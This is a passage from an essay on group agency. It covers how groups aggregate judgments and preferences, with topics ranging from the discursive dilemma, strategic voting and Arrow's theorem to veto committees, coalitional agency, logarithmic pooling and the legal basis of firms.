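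If the court votes only on the verdict, it finds the defendant not liable, as most of the judges think it should. But it has given no reasons, and it could justify the verdict by denying that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, or both. Another customer who had signed the same form would want to know which of these the court had denied.

A group can also take its questions in a fixed order and let the earlier answers bind the later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. If the party is committed to a balanced budget, the first two promises may settle the third question, whatever most members now think.

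A fixed order is a problem because it can determine the result. If the judges take the contract first and the breach second, the defendant is liable. If they begin with the verdict, they find no liability. They then have to deny the breach if they have already found the contract valid, or deny that the contract was valid if they have already found a breach. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of three results from the same opinions.

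Supermajorities avoid contradictions by leaving some questions open. With *k* questions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* always produces consistent judgments, so three questions require support from more than two-thirds of the members. Fewer than a third then dissent from each accepted judgment, so at least one member agrees with all of them. Since that member's views are consistent, the group's judgments are too.

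But two judges out of three are exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, so this court could not reach a judgment on the contract, the breach or the verdict. With ten questions, the threshold rises above 90 per cent. The court could adopt a default, such as letting the defendant go unless enough judges find him liable. But a default favours one answer over its opposite, so it gives up systematicity.

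Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, defend a limited amount of indecision. A committee may do well to postpone a hard question until events settle it, and Scottish criminal law long offered "not proven" as a third verdict. Pettit and List, in *Group Agency* (2011), accept that some organisations often avoid forming a judgment, but insist that an agent must generally be able to form one on the main issues it faces. That seems right for a court, which has to decide what happens to the defendant.

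Giving up anonymity is simpler. If Adler alone decides, the court's judgments are as consistent as hers, but the court loses whatever Brook and Chen know. In a milder version, a chair has the final word only when the votes conflict. In another, the members who know most about a question decide it, as when the bicycle firm's board leaves its finance director to judge whether the firm can afford a plant.

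Majority voting needs no correction if the members' disagreements follow a simple pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that it produces consistent judgments if the members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Adler, Brook and Chen cannot line up this way. If Chen denied the breach as well as the contract, they could line up with Brook in the middle, and the court would adopt Brook's views. Discussion may move members towards such a pattern, but a group cannot rely on this.

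Under a more mathematical rule, the group adopts the consistent set of judgments that overrides the fewest individual votes. In this case the rule produces a three-way tie, because adopting any one judge's views overrides four of the other judges' votes.

In the last method, the judges take a straw vote on every question, look for contradictions and then take a second vote on which judgment to revise. Pettit favours this procedure because the members can consider the particular conflict instead of following a rule made in advance. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, points out that courts do not take such a second vote, and that the vote can cycle.

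This could happen to the three judges, who have a choice between accepting liability, denying the breach and denying the contract. They might rank these as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | accept liability | deny the contract | deny the breach |
| Brook | deny the breach | accept liability | deny the contract |
| Chen | deny the contract | deny the breach | accept liability |

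Adler and Brook prefer accepting liability to denying the contract. Adler and Chen prefer denying the contract to denying the breach. Brook and Chen prefer denying the breach to accepting liability. Every possible revision would therefore lose to another by two votes to one, and the court would need a further rule to settle on one.

### Judgments that most members reject

Pettit concludes that a group can't be rational just by reflecting its members' opinions question by question. It has to check its judgments against one another and correct some of them, which he calls collectivising reason. The corrected judgments may differ from those of most or even all members, as in the company that buys the guard.

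Consistency becomes more important as a group's record grows, because each new decision has to fit with the promises, policies and findings of earlier majorities. A party that in September ignored the promises it made in January and June would struggle to explain its budget to voters, or to plan one.

Two courts whose judges hold identical opinions can reach opposite verdicts if one court votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion. An observer who knew only the judges' views on liability would wrongly predict that both courts would find the defendant not liable. She could predict both verdicts correctly if she also knew each court's voting rule and the judges' views on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached. So a group's judgment on a question can differ from its members' judgments on that question and still be fully predictable from the voting rule and their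 judgments on other questions. This doesn't settle whether the group is an agent in its own right.

How much checking a group has to do is also debatable. A court that always votes on premises will never contradict itself in cases like this one, but its judges never consider which judgment to give up. Flanagan counts the results of such rules as consistent but not necessarily rational, because rationality requires reflection on the conflict, which a straw vote includes.

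Gaus's *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012) contrasts List and Pettit's approach with an "ecological" one inspired by Hayek, the economist Vernon Smith and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. In this tradition, simple rules can serve a group well because they suit its surroundings, even if no member checks the overall result. Ant colonies illustrate this, since they kept their preferences between nests stable although no ant was looking for contradictions. But a colony only has to choose a nest, whereas a court must also give reasons that bind its later decisions.

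### Lying about a premise

So far the judges have voted honestly. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that we should often expect members to vote strategically, and that this undermines Pettit's conclusion. Suppose the court votes on premises and Brook cares more about the verdict than about the reasons. He believes there was a contract, but he knows that if he says so, the court will hold the defendant liable. So he votes against the contract:

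| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable, as derived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | yes | yes | |
| Brook | no (believes yes) | no | |
| Chen | no | yes | |
| Court | no | yes | no |

The defendant is not held liable, as Brook wanted. Chen could have achieved the same result by lying about the breach. If both lie because neither trusts the other to do it, the court will find that there was no contract and no breach, although two of its three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach.

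When the court votes on the verdict, a judge can gain from the opposite lie. Suppose Brook now cares most about the reasons, and the court would justify clearing the defendant by finding a breach but no contract. Brook thinks both findings would be wrong. If he votes to hold the defendant liable, the court finds both a contract and a breach, and in his view is wrong only about the breach.

Moen concludes that the members' concerns determine the result, whichever of these procedures the group uses. If Brook and Chen care about the verdict, the defendant goes free, and if they care about the reasons, he is liable. So the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own makes no difference. Moen thinks a straw vote is no better, because he sees the discussion before the second vote as bargaining between individuals.

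Lying can also give a group a belief that none of its members holds. Moen imagines a three-member party that will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that the emissions cause global warming, that cutting them will not harm the economy, and that cutting them will not intolerably restrict liberty. One member accepts all three premises. The other two accept the first, but each doubts a different one of the remaining premises and so opposes the cuts. If those two don't know how the others will vote, they may reject every premise to make sure the party doesn't support the cuts. The party then officially denies that emissions cause warming, although every member believes that they do.

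Moen argues that such a party cannot be an agent on Dennett's account, because treating it as a rational believer leads us to expect that it will accept obvious truths. This seems hasty, since people also persuade themselves of convenient falsehoods, and an observer who knew that the party opposed emission cuts might predict its denial quite well. Moen's claim that the explanation lies with the members is more convincing. The party gathered evidence without difficulty, but the members who had it misreported it.

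A procedure is incentive-compatible if each member does best by following it honestly. Moen cites a 2007 theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about groups that decide logically connected questions. If a procedure works for all combinations of views, always gives complete and consistent judgments and responds sensibly to votes, some member will in some case be able to change the result by voting untruthfully. The only exception is a procedure in which one member decides everything. However, a member who can change the result by lying may not want to, and the defence of Pettit's view depends on this difference.

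Pettit and List offer two replies in *Group Agency*. One is to fit the procedure to what the members care about. If they all care only about the verdict, they should vote on the verdict, and if they all care only about the reasons, they should vote on the premises. Either way, no one has a motive to lie. Moen objects that the members' concerns still determine the result, since lying under another procedure would have led to the same one. The method also fails if some members care about the verdict and others about the reasons.

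Their other reply is that a group could change what its members care about. It could persuade them to care about reasons, or develop an ethos in which they approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen accepts that if honesty itself became the members' main concern, the group's procedure really would determine its judgments. But an ethos can enforce honesty only if the members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and actually disapprove of lying. He doubts that members would disapprove of lying in cases like the court's, because Brook and Chen form a majority and both like the result. Pettit and List admit that it is hard to see how to give members the right preferences.

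This problem is probably more serious in some groups than in others. Moen relies on constructed examples, which show that people can gain by lying but not how often they do it. Judges who publish their reasons would find it awkward to call a form of contract invalid in March after upholding it in January. Members of a party committee that meets in private have less to stop them from lying.

### A board that sets accounting standards

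Alexander and Morley question whether the theorem's conditions describe real groups. Their main case is the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules for company accounts apply in more than a hundred countries. They draw on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor, and find that the board broke every condition.

Two men picked all fourteen of the first members, and a former member recalled that they largely thought alike. The group still split between "space cadets", as their opponents called them, who wanted to value assets at current market prices, and "dinosaurs", who preferred other methods. The space cadets often prevailed by force of personality, and it helped that many of their opponents weren't native English speakers. Some members also wrote text for the staff who were supposed to draft proposals independently.

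The predecessor board once copied an American standard almost word for word, with little discussion of its content, because missing a deadline would have ended the board's authority. Members voted for it so that the board would survive, whatever they thought of the details. The later board also contradicted itself when it withdrew a draft whose definition of a liability conflicted with the board's framework, even though a standard already in force used a very similar definition.

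Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. Universal domain requires a procedure to handle every possible set of opinions, whether or not they all turn up, so choosing like-minded members makes the dilemma less likely without refuting the theorem. Pettit and List reply that disagreement is common even in expert panels with no conflicts of interest, and the quarrel over market prices supports them. The board also gave some members more influence and treated some propositions differently, but Pettit and List expect groups to escape the theorem in these ways.

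Alexander and Morley's stronger point is that failures of systematicity often have ordinary explanations in terms of individuals. The members bargained, feared for the board's future and gave way to forceful colleagues. These explanations don't require a group that reasons for itself, so the theorem alone cannot show that a given organisation does so. To show that, one would have to look at how its members reach and revise their decisions.

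### Whether a group has to be rational

The accounting board issued standards despite its contradiction about liabilities, which raises doubt about whether a group agent has to meet the standard of rationality that makes aggregating judgments so difficult. Sugden (2012) poses this question in the title of *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* and observes that the aggregation of judgments is central to *Group Agency*.

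Flanagan argues that a group does not always reach consistent judgments. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing how her brain produced the intention. A group can't speak for itself in this way, he says, so we have to infer its intentions from the members' votes and the rule for combining them. Since no acceptable rule guarantees consistency, some intentions we correctly attribute to groups will conflict with the groups' beliefs.

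His example is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1949. Five of the nine justices upheld a law that let citizens of the District of Columbia bring certain cases in federal courts. Three of the five held that Congress could do this even though the District is not a state, and the other two held that the District counted as a state for this purpose. A majority of the court rejected each argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but everyone understood that the court had upheld the law.

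Flanagan still requires a minimum of rationality. If the majority's preferences among several plans are circular, he thinks we should hesitate to say that the group intends any of them. But he does not require a group's intentions to follow from its beliefs.

His premise that we can identify a group's intentions only through its voting rule is doubtful. A stranger who sees the bicycle firm buy land in the port town, order machines and hire engineers can tell that it intends to build a plant, without knowing how its board votes. If agency is defined by behaviour, this is how we normally find out what any agent is trying to do.

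*Group Agency* replies to cases like *Tidewater*. Its test is whether we think something has gone wrong when a group is inconsistent, so a group can pass without always being consistent. Frankfurter plainly thought something had gone wrong in *Tidewater*. He also had a practical reason to think so, because a lower court that wants to follow such a decision has no majority argument to apply.

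## How conflicting goals are combined

The justices in *Tidewater* disagreed about what the law was. Members of a group can also agree on every fact but want different things, and then more evidence won't settle their disagreement. To act as one agent, the group needs a way to turn their conflicting preferences into a common goal. The obvious way is to take a majority vote on each pair of options, but this can give the group circular preferences, like those that make a firm pay to move from site to site and back.

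### Three directors and a land dealer

Suppose the bicycle firm's board has three directors, who rank three sites for the new plant:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | port | inland | capital |
| Bose | inland | capital | port |
| Cole | capital | port | inland |

Ames and Cole prefer the port to the inland site, Ames and Bose prefer the inland site to the capital, and Bose and Cole prefer the capital to the port. The board's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although no individual director's preferences do.

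The firm owns the port site. A land dealer offers to exchange it for his site in the capital, for a fee of 10,000, and Bose and Cole vote to accept. He then offers his inland site for the one in the capital, at the same fee, and Ames and Bose vote to accept. Finally he offers the port site back for the inland one, again for 10,000, and Ames and Cole vote to accept. The firm owns the port site again but has paid 30,000. Each director voted for two of the three exchanges, but all of them would have been better off if the board had refused all three.

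The dealer's scheme works only if the directors don't anticipate it. If they knew all three offers in advance, Bose and Cole would refuse to leave the capital, because they would realise that moving inland would lead to a move back to the port, which both like less than the capital. The firm would then pay one fee and stay in the capital. Its location would still depend on which offers the dealer made and in what order.

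The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule solves the problem. His theorem covers any group of two or more members with at least three options. The rule must turn every possible combination of the members' rankings into a group ranking that covers all the options and has no circles. If all the members prefer one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rule that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group prefers one option to another whenever one particular member does.

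Majority voting fails Arrow's test because it can produce a circular ranking. A points system avoids this, but it lets a third option affect the ranking of the other two. If each director gives 2 points to the best site, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst, all three sites tie on 3 points. If Bose then hears bad news about the capital and moves it to the bottom of his ranking, the port beats the inland site by 4 points to 3, although no director has changed their mind about which of those two is better. The discursive dilemma is the corresponding problem for judgments.

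### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rules use only the order in which members rank the options, not how strongly they prefer one to another, so a director who slightly prefers the port counts as much as one who would resign over it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi analyzed groups that use their members' utilities instead.

Suppose that the members and the group all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Apart from a constant, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

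U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

If two gambles give every member the same expected utility, the group must find them equally good, so its utility can depend only on the members' utilities. An even gamble between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each member and for the group. The same holds for uneven gambles, with the average weighted by the odds. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, possibly with a constant added, preserves these averages.

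A weighted sum cannot run in a circle, because it gives each option a single number. Suppose the directors' utilities are as follows:

| | Port | Inland | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Bose | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Cole | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 15 | 14 | 19 |

With equal weights, the firm builds in the capital. If Ames has twice the weight of the others, the totals become 25, 18 and 19, and the firm builds at the port. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights have no fixed meaning either, because doubling all of Ames's utilities would represent her preferences equally well and have the same effect as doubling her weight. To set the weights, someone has to decide how to compare one director's satisfaction with another's.

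### A cake for two

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research on the theory of agency, uses a simple example to argue that weighted sums are too inflexible. Alice and Bob have to share a cake, and each one's utility is simply the amount he or she gets. If Alice gets a fraction *x* and has weight *w*, the group's utility is

U = *w* · *x* + (1 − *w*) · (1 − *x*)

With *w* = 0.6, this comes to 0.4 + 0.2*x*, which is highest when *x* is 1, so Alice gets the whole cake. If her weight is below a half, Bob gets it all. With equal weights, U is 0.5 for every division, so the group has no preference between them, and anyone could get Alice the whole cake by offering the group a tiny bribe.

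If the group instead maximises the product of the shares, *x*(1 − *x*), Alice and Bob get half each. The product is 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 if one of them gets 70 per cent, and 0 if either gets nothing. The group can still favour one of them by using the weights as exponents. The product *x*ʷ(1 − *x*)¹⁻ʷ is highest when *x* equals *w*, so a weight of 0.6 gives Alice 60 per cent of the cake rather than all of it.

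The product rule violates independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. Suppose a group ranks options by multiplying Alice's and Bob's expected shares of a cake. It is indifferent between giving Alice the whole cake and giving Bob the whole cake, since the product is 0 either way. Now replace each option with a coin toss between that option and giving Bob the cake. Bob's option is unchanged, so its product is still 0. Alice's option now gives each of them an expected half, so its product is 0.25, and the group prefers it.

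The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who calls this approach geometric rationality, thinks the group is right to prefer the coin toss. He argues that the independence axiom is unjustified because rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness through an agreement, or even through one they would have made. Independence requires the group to judge each result of the toss as if the other had never been possible. But if Alice wins, it is fair for her to have the whole cake only because Bob could have won it. The group must therefore remember the agreement. If it recalculated the product after the toss, it would cut the cake in half even though Alice had won.

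John Nash had already proposed in 1950 that bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without one. This avoids the trouble with units, because doubling all of Bob's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best division unchanged. But it also favours the party with more bargaining power. If Bob could get a fifth of a cake without a deal and Alice could get nothing, the rule would maximise *x*(0.8 − *x*), where *x* is Alice's share, and she would get 40 per cent.

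Defenders of the weighted sum reply that the cake is a special case. If each extra slice gave less pleasure than the one before, with utility equal to the square root of the amount, equal weights would produce an even split. More generally, if a group can choose between options at random, every arrangement in which nobody can gain without someone else losing maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities. Members who want such an arrangement therefore only have to bargain over the weights.

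Even people whose utility is the amount of cake they get may accept a rule that sometimes gives them none. Suppose a group of two has 6 to spend, and a cake costs 2 to supply to one of them and 3 to the other. Each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If the group spends everything on the cheaper person, each expects half of three cakes, or 1.5. If it always spends 3 on each, each expects only 1.25.

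Ngo accepts this but thinks the deal would be hard to keep. Both people have a reason to lie about what it costs to supply them, and whoever learns they will get no more cake has a reason to leave. The defenders seem right about the best bargain between people who know each other's preferences and cannot back out. Ngo's objections matter when those conditions fail, as they do in most groups of people.

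### Committees in which everyone has a veto

A group can avoid weighing its members' goals against one another by giving each member a veto over any change. A board with this rule would have refused all of the land dealer's offers, since Ames opposed the first, Cole the second and Bose the third. Such a board can never pay for a series of changes that returns it to where it started, because it accepts a change only if no member is worse off once the fee is counted.

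John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that these committees are often a better model of real systems than a single utility function. Suppose the bicycle firm has two owners, Ivo and Jana. X is a plant at the port with a railway siding, X-minus is the same plant without the siding, and Y is an inland plant.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | X | X-minus | Y |
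| Jana | Y | X | X-minus |

The owners will gladly exchange port plant X-minus for port plant X. Ivo vetoes any move from either port plant to Y, and Jana vetoes any move from Y to either one.

No utility function fits these choices. If X and Y had different utilities, the firm would move from the lower one to the higher one. It doesn't move in either direction, so X and Y must have the same utility. By the same argument, X-minus and Y must have the same utility. X and X-minus would then be equal too, but the owners prefer X to X-minus.

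Wentworth also shows that a veto committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member's utility is one coordinate, and the committee prefers one option to another if it is higher on every coordinate. Here X is at (3, 2), X-minus at (2, 1) and Y at (1, 3). The committee prefers X to X-minus because X is higher on both coordinates. It has no preference between Y and either of the others, because Y is higher only on Jana's coordinate. More complicated preferences may require more members.

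His main example is a financial market, where people trade only if both sides expect to gain. What the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders are rich, and that depends on what happened earlier. Two markets with the same prices may therefore respond differently to the same offer. Economists say that the market has no representative agent, meaning that no single utility function summarises its behaviour.

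Vetoes work well only if there is a status quo to keep. If the firm has no plant and the owners must choose between X and Y, the veto rule can't settle the choice.

### Why such a committee might give up its vetoes

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker concedes that a system may lack a utility function even if nobody can pump money out of it. To have a utility function, it must also never pass up free money. Ivo and Jana's firm can fail this requirement. Suppose the firm has X-minus, and someone offers to swap X-minus for Y and then Y for X. Both owners would gain from making the two trades, but Ivo vetoes the first.

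*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) concludes that the owners have a reason to agree on more complete preferences, and in it Wentworth withdraws his earlier view. Before any offers arrive, Ivo promises not to block moves from X-minus to Y, and Jana promises not to block moves from Y to X. But one kind of offer may be much more common than the other. Suppose the owners see a 10 per cent chance of having X-minus and being offered Y, and a 40 per cent chance of having Y and being offered X. If both gave up their vetoes, Jana would be four times as likely to lose her favourite plant as to gain it.

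The solution is to make the promises partly random. Ivo gives up his veto for certain, and a lottery gives Jana a one-in-four chance of having to give up hers. The contract then moves 10 percentage points of probability from X-minus to Y and another 10 from Y to X. The chance of Y is unchanged, but X becomes 10 points more likely and X-minus 10 points less likely, which both owners want.

After the lottery, a utility function can describe the firm's choices. If Jana has lost her veto, the firm ranks X above Y and Y above X-minus. If she has kept it, the firm prefers both X and Y to X-minus and won't trade X for Y or Y for X, so X and Y can have the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar argument for any finite set of options. They add that if a market has no representative agent, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

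Its authors offer the argument as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and point out most of the conditions it needs. The members must be able to make any contract they like and must agree on how to share the gains. They must also expect the same offers. If Jana thought offers of Y would be rare and Ivo thought they would be common, there might be no lottery both would accept, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement. The owners are also oddly short-sighted, since they plan ahead when signing the contract but judge each later offer only by whether it improves on what they have. Owners who looked further ahead would value a plant partly for what they could exchange it for. That value changes with time and new information, so they would have to agree on a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

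Contracts also cost money to draw up, and private information can prevent a deal from which everyone would gain. A buyer and a seller may each know only their own valuation of a good, and either might value it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in this case no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when both would benefit, unless an outsider subsidises it.

Elliott Thornley, commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, objects that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, in which the group refuses any offer that some member ranks below what the group has now. Ivo and Jana could instead apply their vetoes to whole plans. If they knew that both offers were coming, they would then accept Y on the way from X-minus to X, without agreeing on whether X or Y is better. So the case for complete preferences is strongest for a committee that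 has to judge each offer as it comes. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues more broadly that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

### Bargaining over procedures

A group that uses a weighted sum, a product or a randomised contract must find out what its members want. Usually it can only ask them, and they may lie. In 2025 Ngo proposed a theory called coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of members that both compete and cooperate. He thinks the members should bargain over procedures for making decisions, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. He also thinks the procedures should be incentive-compatible, as when Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice cuts evenly because Bob will take the larger piece, and neither has to trust the other.

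Ngo suggests a different procedure for each part of decision-making, with a market for predictions. Suppose the bicycle firm averages two directors' forecasts of strong demand. If one says 0.6 and the other believes 0.4, the second can bring the average down to 0.4 by saying 0.2. In a prediction market, directors would instead trade a ticket that pays 100 if demand is strong. At a price of 60, someone who believes the chance is 0.25 expects to make 35 on each ticket she sells, and her selling pushes the price towards her estimate. The group then uses the price as its probability.

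A market rewards honesty only if the trader's other interests are small. The sales director whose bonus depends on the new plant might accept a loss on tickets to keep the price high. Other directors could profit by selling to her, but only if they knew enough to recognise that the price was too high.

Ngo would use an auction to choose between plans, but describes this choice as a hunch. A plan such as building a plant involves many actions that have to fit together, so one plan has to control them all. If the firm picked the plan with the highest claimed value, every sponsor would exaggerate their plan's value. In an auction, sponsors bid for the right to carry out their plans, and the winner pays the bid and receives whatever the plan earns. A sponsor who expects to earn 22 million will not bid more than that.

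Members' values have to be combined by another method, because no later event will show that one member's values were correct. Ngo favours a vote by random ballot, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory to follow. One ballot is drawn at random and decides the result, so each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. A voter has no tactical reason to vote against her favourite, since her ballot matters only if it is drawn.

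Random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob each value their own favourite option at 10 and the other's favourite at 0, and both value a third option at 7. Each can expect 5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 7 if both vote for the compromise. If Bob votes for the compromise and Alice secretly votes for her favourite, she can expect 8.5 and he can expect 3.5, so the deal needs enforcement, like the bargain over the cake. Another weakness, Ngo notes, is that members may start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

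He hypothesizes that rational members who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. The coalition's beliefs would be the market's prices, and its goals would be the results of its votes. He calls the work vague and tentative, but finds some support in a result by Andrew Critch. Harsanyi's theorem assumed that members agree on the probabilities. Critch showed that if they don't, an efficient bargain shifts influence toward members whose predictions prove more accurate. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she gives rain a probability of 0.8 while he gives it 0.2, she will have four times his weight after it rains.

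One critic objects that such coalitions are unstable because the members may choose a leader by lot. The group would then maximise the leader's expected utility, and the other members would become parts of a machine. The critic compares this to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms so specialised that casual observers take it for a single jellyfish. The critic also points out that a simple chess program pursues goals without containing any members. Ngo agrees that the division into smaller agents eventually stops, at parts that do something as limited as picking up a cup within the next second.

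In response to the charge of instability, he argues that choosing a leader at random is very inefficient. In the random ballot example, it would give Alice and Bob an expected 5 each, while a compromise would give them 7. He admits that coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but claims that other countries tend to overtake those that do. Another participant doubts that this pattern will last, because democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century.

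Ngo's point about inefficiency holds when a good compromise is available. His cake example has none, because tossing a coin for the whole cake gives each person half on average, the same as cutting it. A coalition therefore has most reason to resist rule by one member when its members' interests overlap. His historical claim is much weaker support, because countries differ in wealth, size and allies as well as in how they are governed.

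### Wholes and parts of the same kind

If a coalition's prices and votes amount to beliefs and goals, the coalition is itself an agent and can join a larger one. Kulveit requires any theory of agents composed of agents to treat a group as the same type of object as its members, so that the theory applies equally to a department, the company it belongs to and an alliance of companies. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

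Kulveit also wants to describe conflicts between levels, such as a whole that gains agency while its members lose it, or a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal. The objects must represent something like beliefs and goals. He thinks an existing theory called Cartesian frames partly does this but is better suited to actions.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents an agent as a table. Each row is an act the agent can choose, each column is a possible state of its environment, and each cell gives the outcome. Mathematical operations on these tables combine several agents into one or pick out a smaller agent inside a larger one, such as the sales department of a corporation. The group may have acts available that no member has, whereas in Arrow's theorem the members and the group all rank the same options. The tables don't show which outcomes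 an agent wants or which states it expects.

A reviewer of Kulveit's post offers a toy model in which two players are agents but the pair they form is not. Each player chooses heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A choice counts as intentional if it would be the single best one under some beliefs and some utility function. A toss can meet this test for one player, for example if she wants to differ from the other player but believes that he will match any side she picks and that only a toss gives her an even chance. Two tosses can never meet it for the pair, whatever the pair's utility function. They make the four combinations of heads and tails equally likely, so their expected utility is the average of the four, and the pair could have directly chosen a combination at least as good as that average. The pair does pass the test if each player picks a side.

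### Logarithmic pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet the demand for a single type of object by describing every agent, whole or part, as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about. If the members' distributions are *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, with weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1, the group's distribution is their logarithmic pool:

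*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) · *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ · *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ · … · *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ

*Z* is the number that makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that member gives it. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because training a neural network usually means maximising the logarithm of a probability.

The formula raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results, as geometric rationality does with shares of a cake. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The group spreads its probability over all the outcomes instead of always choosing the one with the highest sum. If any member with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the group does too, so each such member has a kind of veto.

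A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose two partners both mainly want to make city bicycles, and each also has a minor interest:

| | City | Racing | Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Partner B | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Simple average | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |

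With natural logarithms and equal weights, each partner's expected utility is about −0.33 alone, −0.20 in the logarithmic pool and −0.56 under the simple average. Both partners gain from the logarithmic pool because it nearly eliminates the products that either dislikes. The simple average leaves each partner with a 5 per cent chance of a product they hardly want.

Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. An average is equivalent to choosing a member at random and following that member's distribution, so each member risks having another's distribution followed. Logarithmic pooling can make every member strictly better off if there are at least three outcomes. For any number of members, and any weights that don't give one member everything, some set of distributions has this result. In the explicit construction, as in the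 partners' case, everyone favours one outcome and each member has a minor private interest.

With only two outcomes, two members who differ can never both gain. Suppose member *i* gives the first outcome probability *x*ᵢ and the pool gives it *x*. The member's gain is then

Δᵢ = (*x* − *x*ᵢ) · log(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ))

A member therefore gains only if the pool makes its preferred outcome more likely. But the pool's probability for an outcome always lies between the two members' probabilities. If they give the first outcome 0.6 and 0.9, a pool with equal weights gives it 0.79, so the member that gave 0.6 gains about 0.08 and the other loses about 0.25. If the members prefer opposite outcomes, both lose.

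Even with more outcomes, some sets of members cannot all gain under any weights, and nobody gains by joining a member that gives every outcome the same probability. But if every member gains from a group's distribution, any sufficiently similar distribution also has a set of members who all gain from it.

The theory also applies to groups inside groups. A member can be replaced by several smaller parts without changing the whole, as long as the parts pool to the member's distribution and their weights add up to the member's weight. But what benefits the member may not benefit all its parts. A department might gain from a merger while one of its teams loses, even though the team's preferences are part of the department's. A member can also be divided in many ways, because any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be produced by pooling any number of different sets of members.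 The mathematics alone therefore cannot show which parts an agent really has, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the parts they describe correspond to identifiable components of a trained network.

The measure of gain is also questionable, because an agent scores highest on it when its favourite outcome is certain, rather than when outcomes follow its own distribution. Much of what the two partners gain by pooling comes from making city bicycles almost certain, which either could have done alone. And when the same distribution represents both what an agent expects and what it wants, a director who predicts weak demand cannot be distinguished from one who hopes for it. This falls short of the theory Kulveit wants, which could represent beliefs and goals at each level.

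Members can also manipulate the pool. Suppose there are only two products, and one partner gives city bicycles a probability of 0.8 while the other gives them 0.2. With equal weights, the pool is 0.5. If the first partner claims 0.99 instead, the pool rises to 0.83, which is higher than the 0.8 he actually favours. The pool therefore reflects what the members want only if they have a reason to report it truthfully.

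## How firms get their members to act for the firm

Once a group has settled on a goal, its members still have to carry it out. The bicycle firm's directors may vote to build a plant in the capital, but engineers, clerks and drivers will have to build and run it. Most of them had no vote and don't care where the plant stands. The firm can pay them and give them orders because the law lets it have money of its own and entitles certain people to act in its name.

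### A separate pool of assets

*The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) describes a firm as the common party to many contracts. The bicycle firm's employees, suppliers and customers mostly have no contracts with one another, but each has one with the firm. To make these contracts, the firm needs managers with the authority to commit it, and assets that the other parties can claim if it breaks them. A shopkeeper who works alone has both as a human being, but an organisation has them only if the law treats it as a person.

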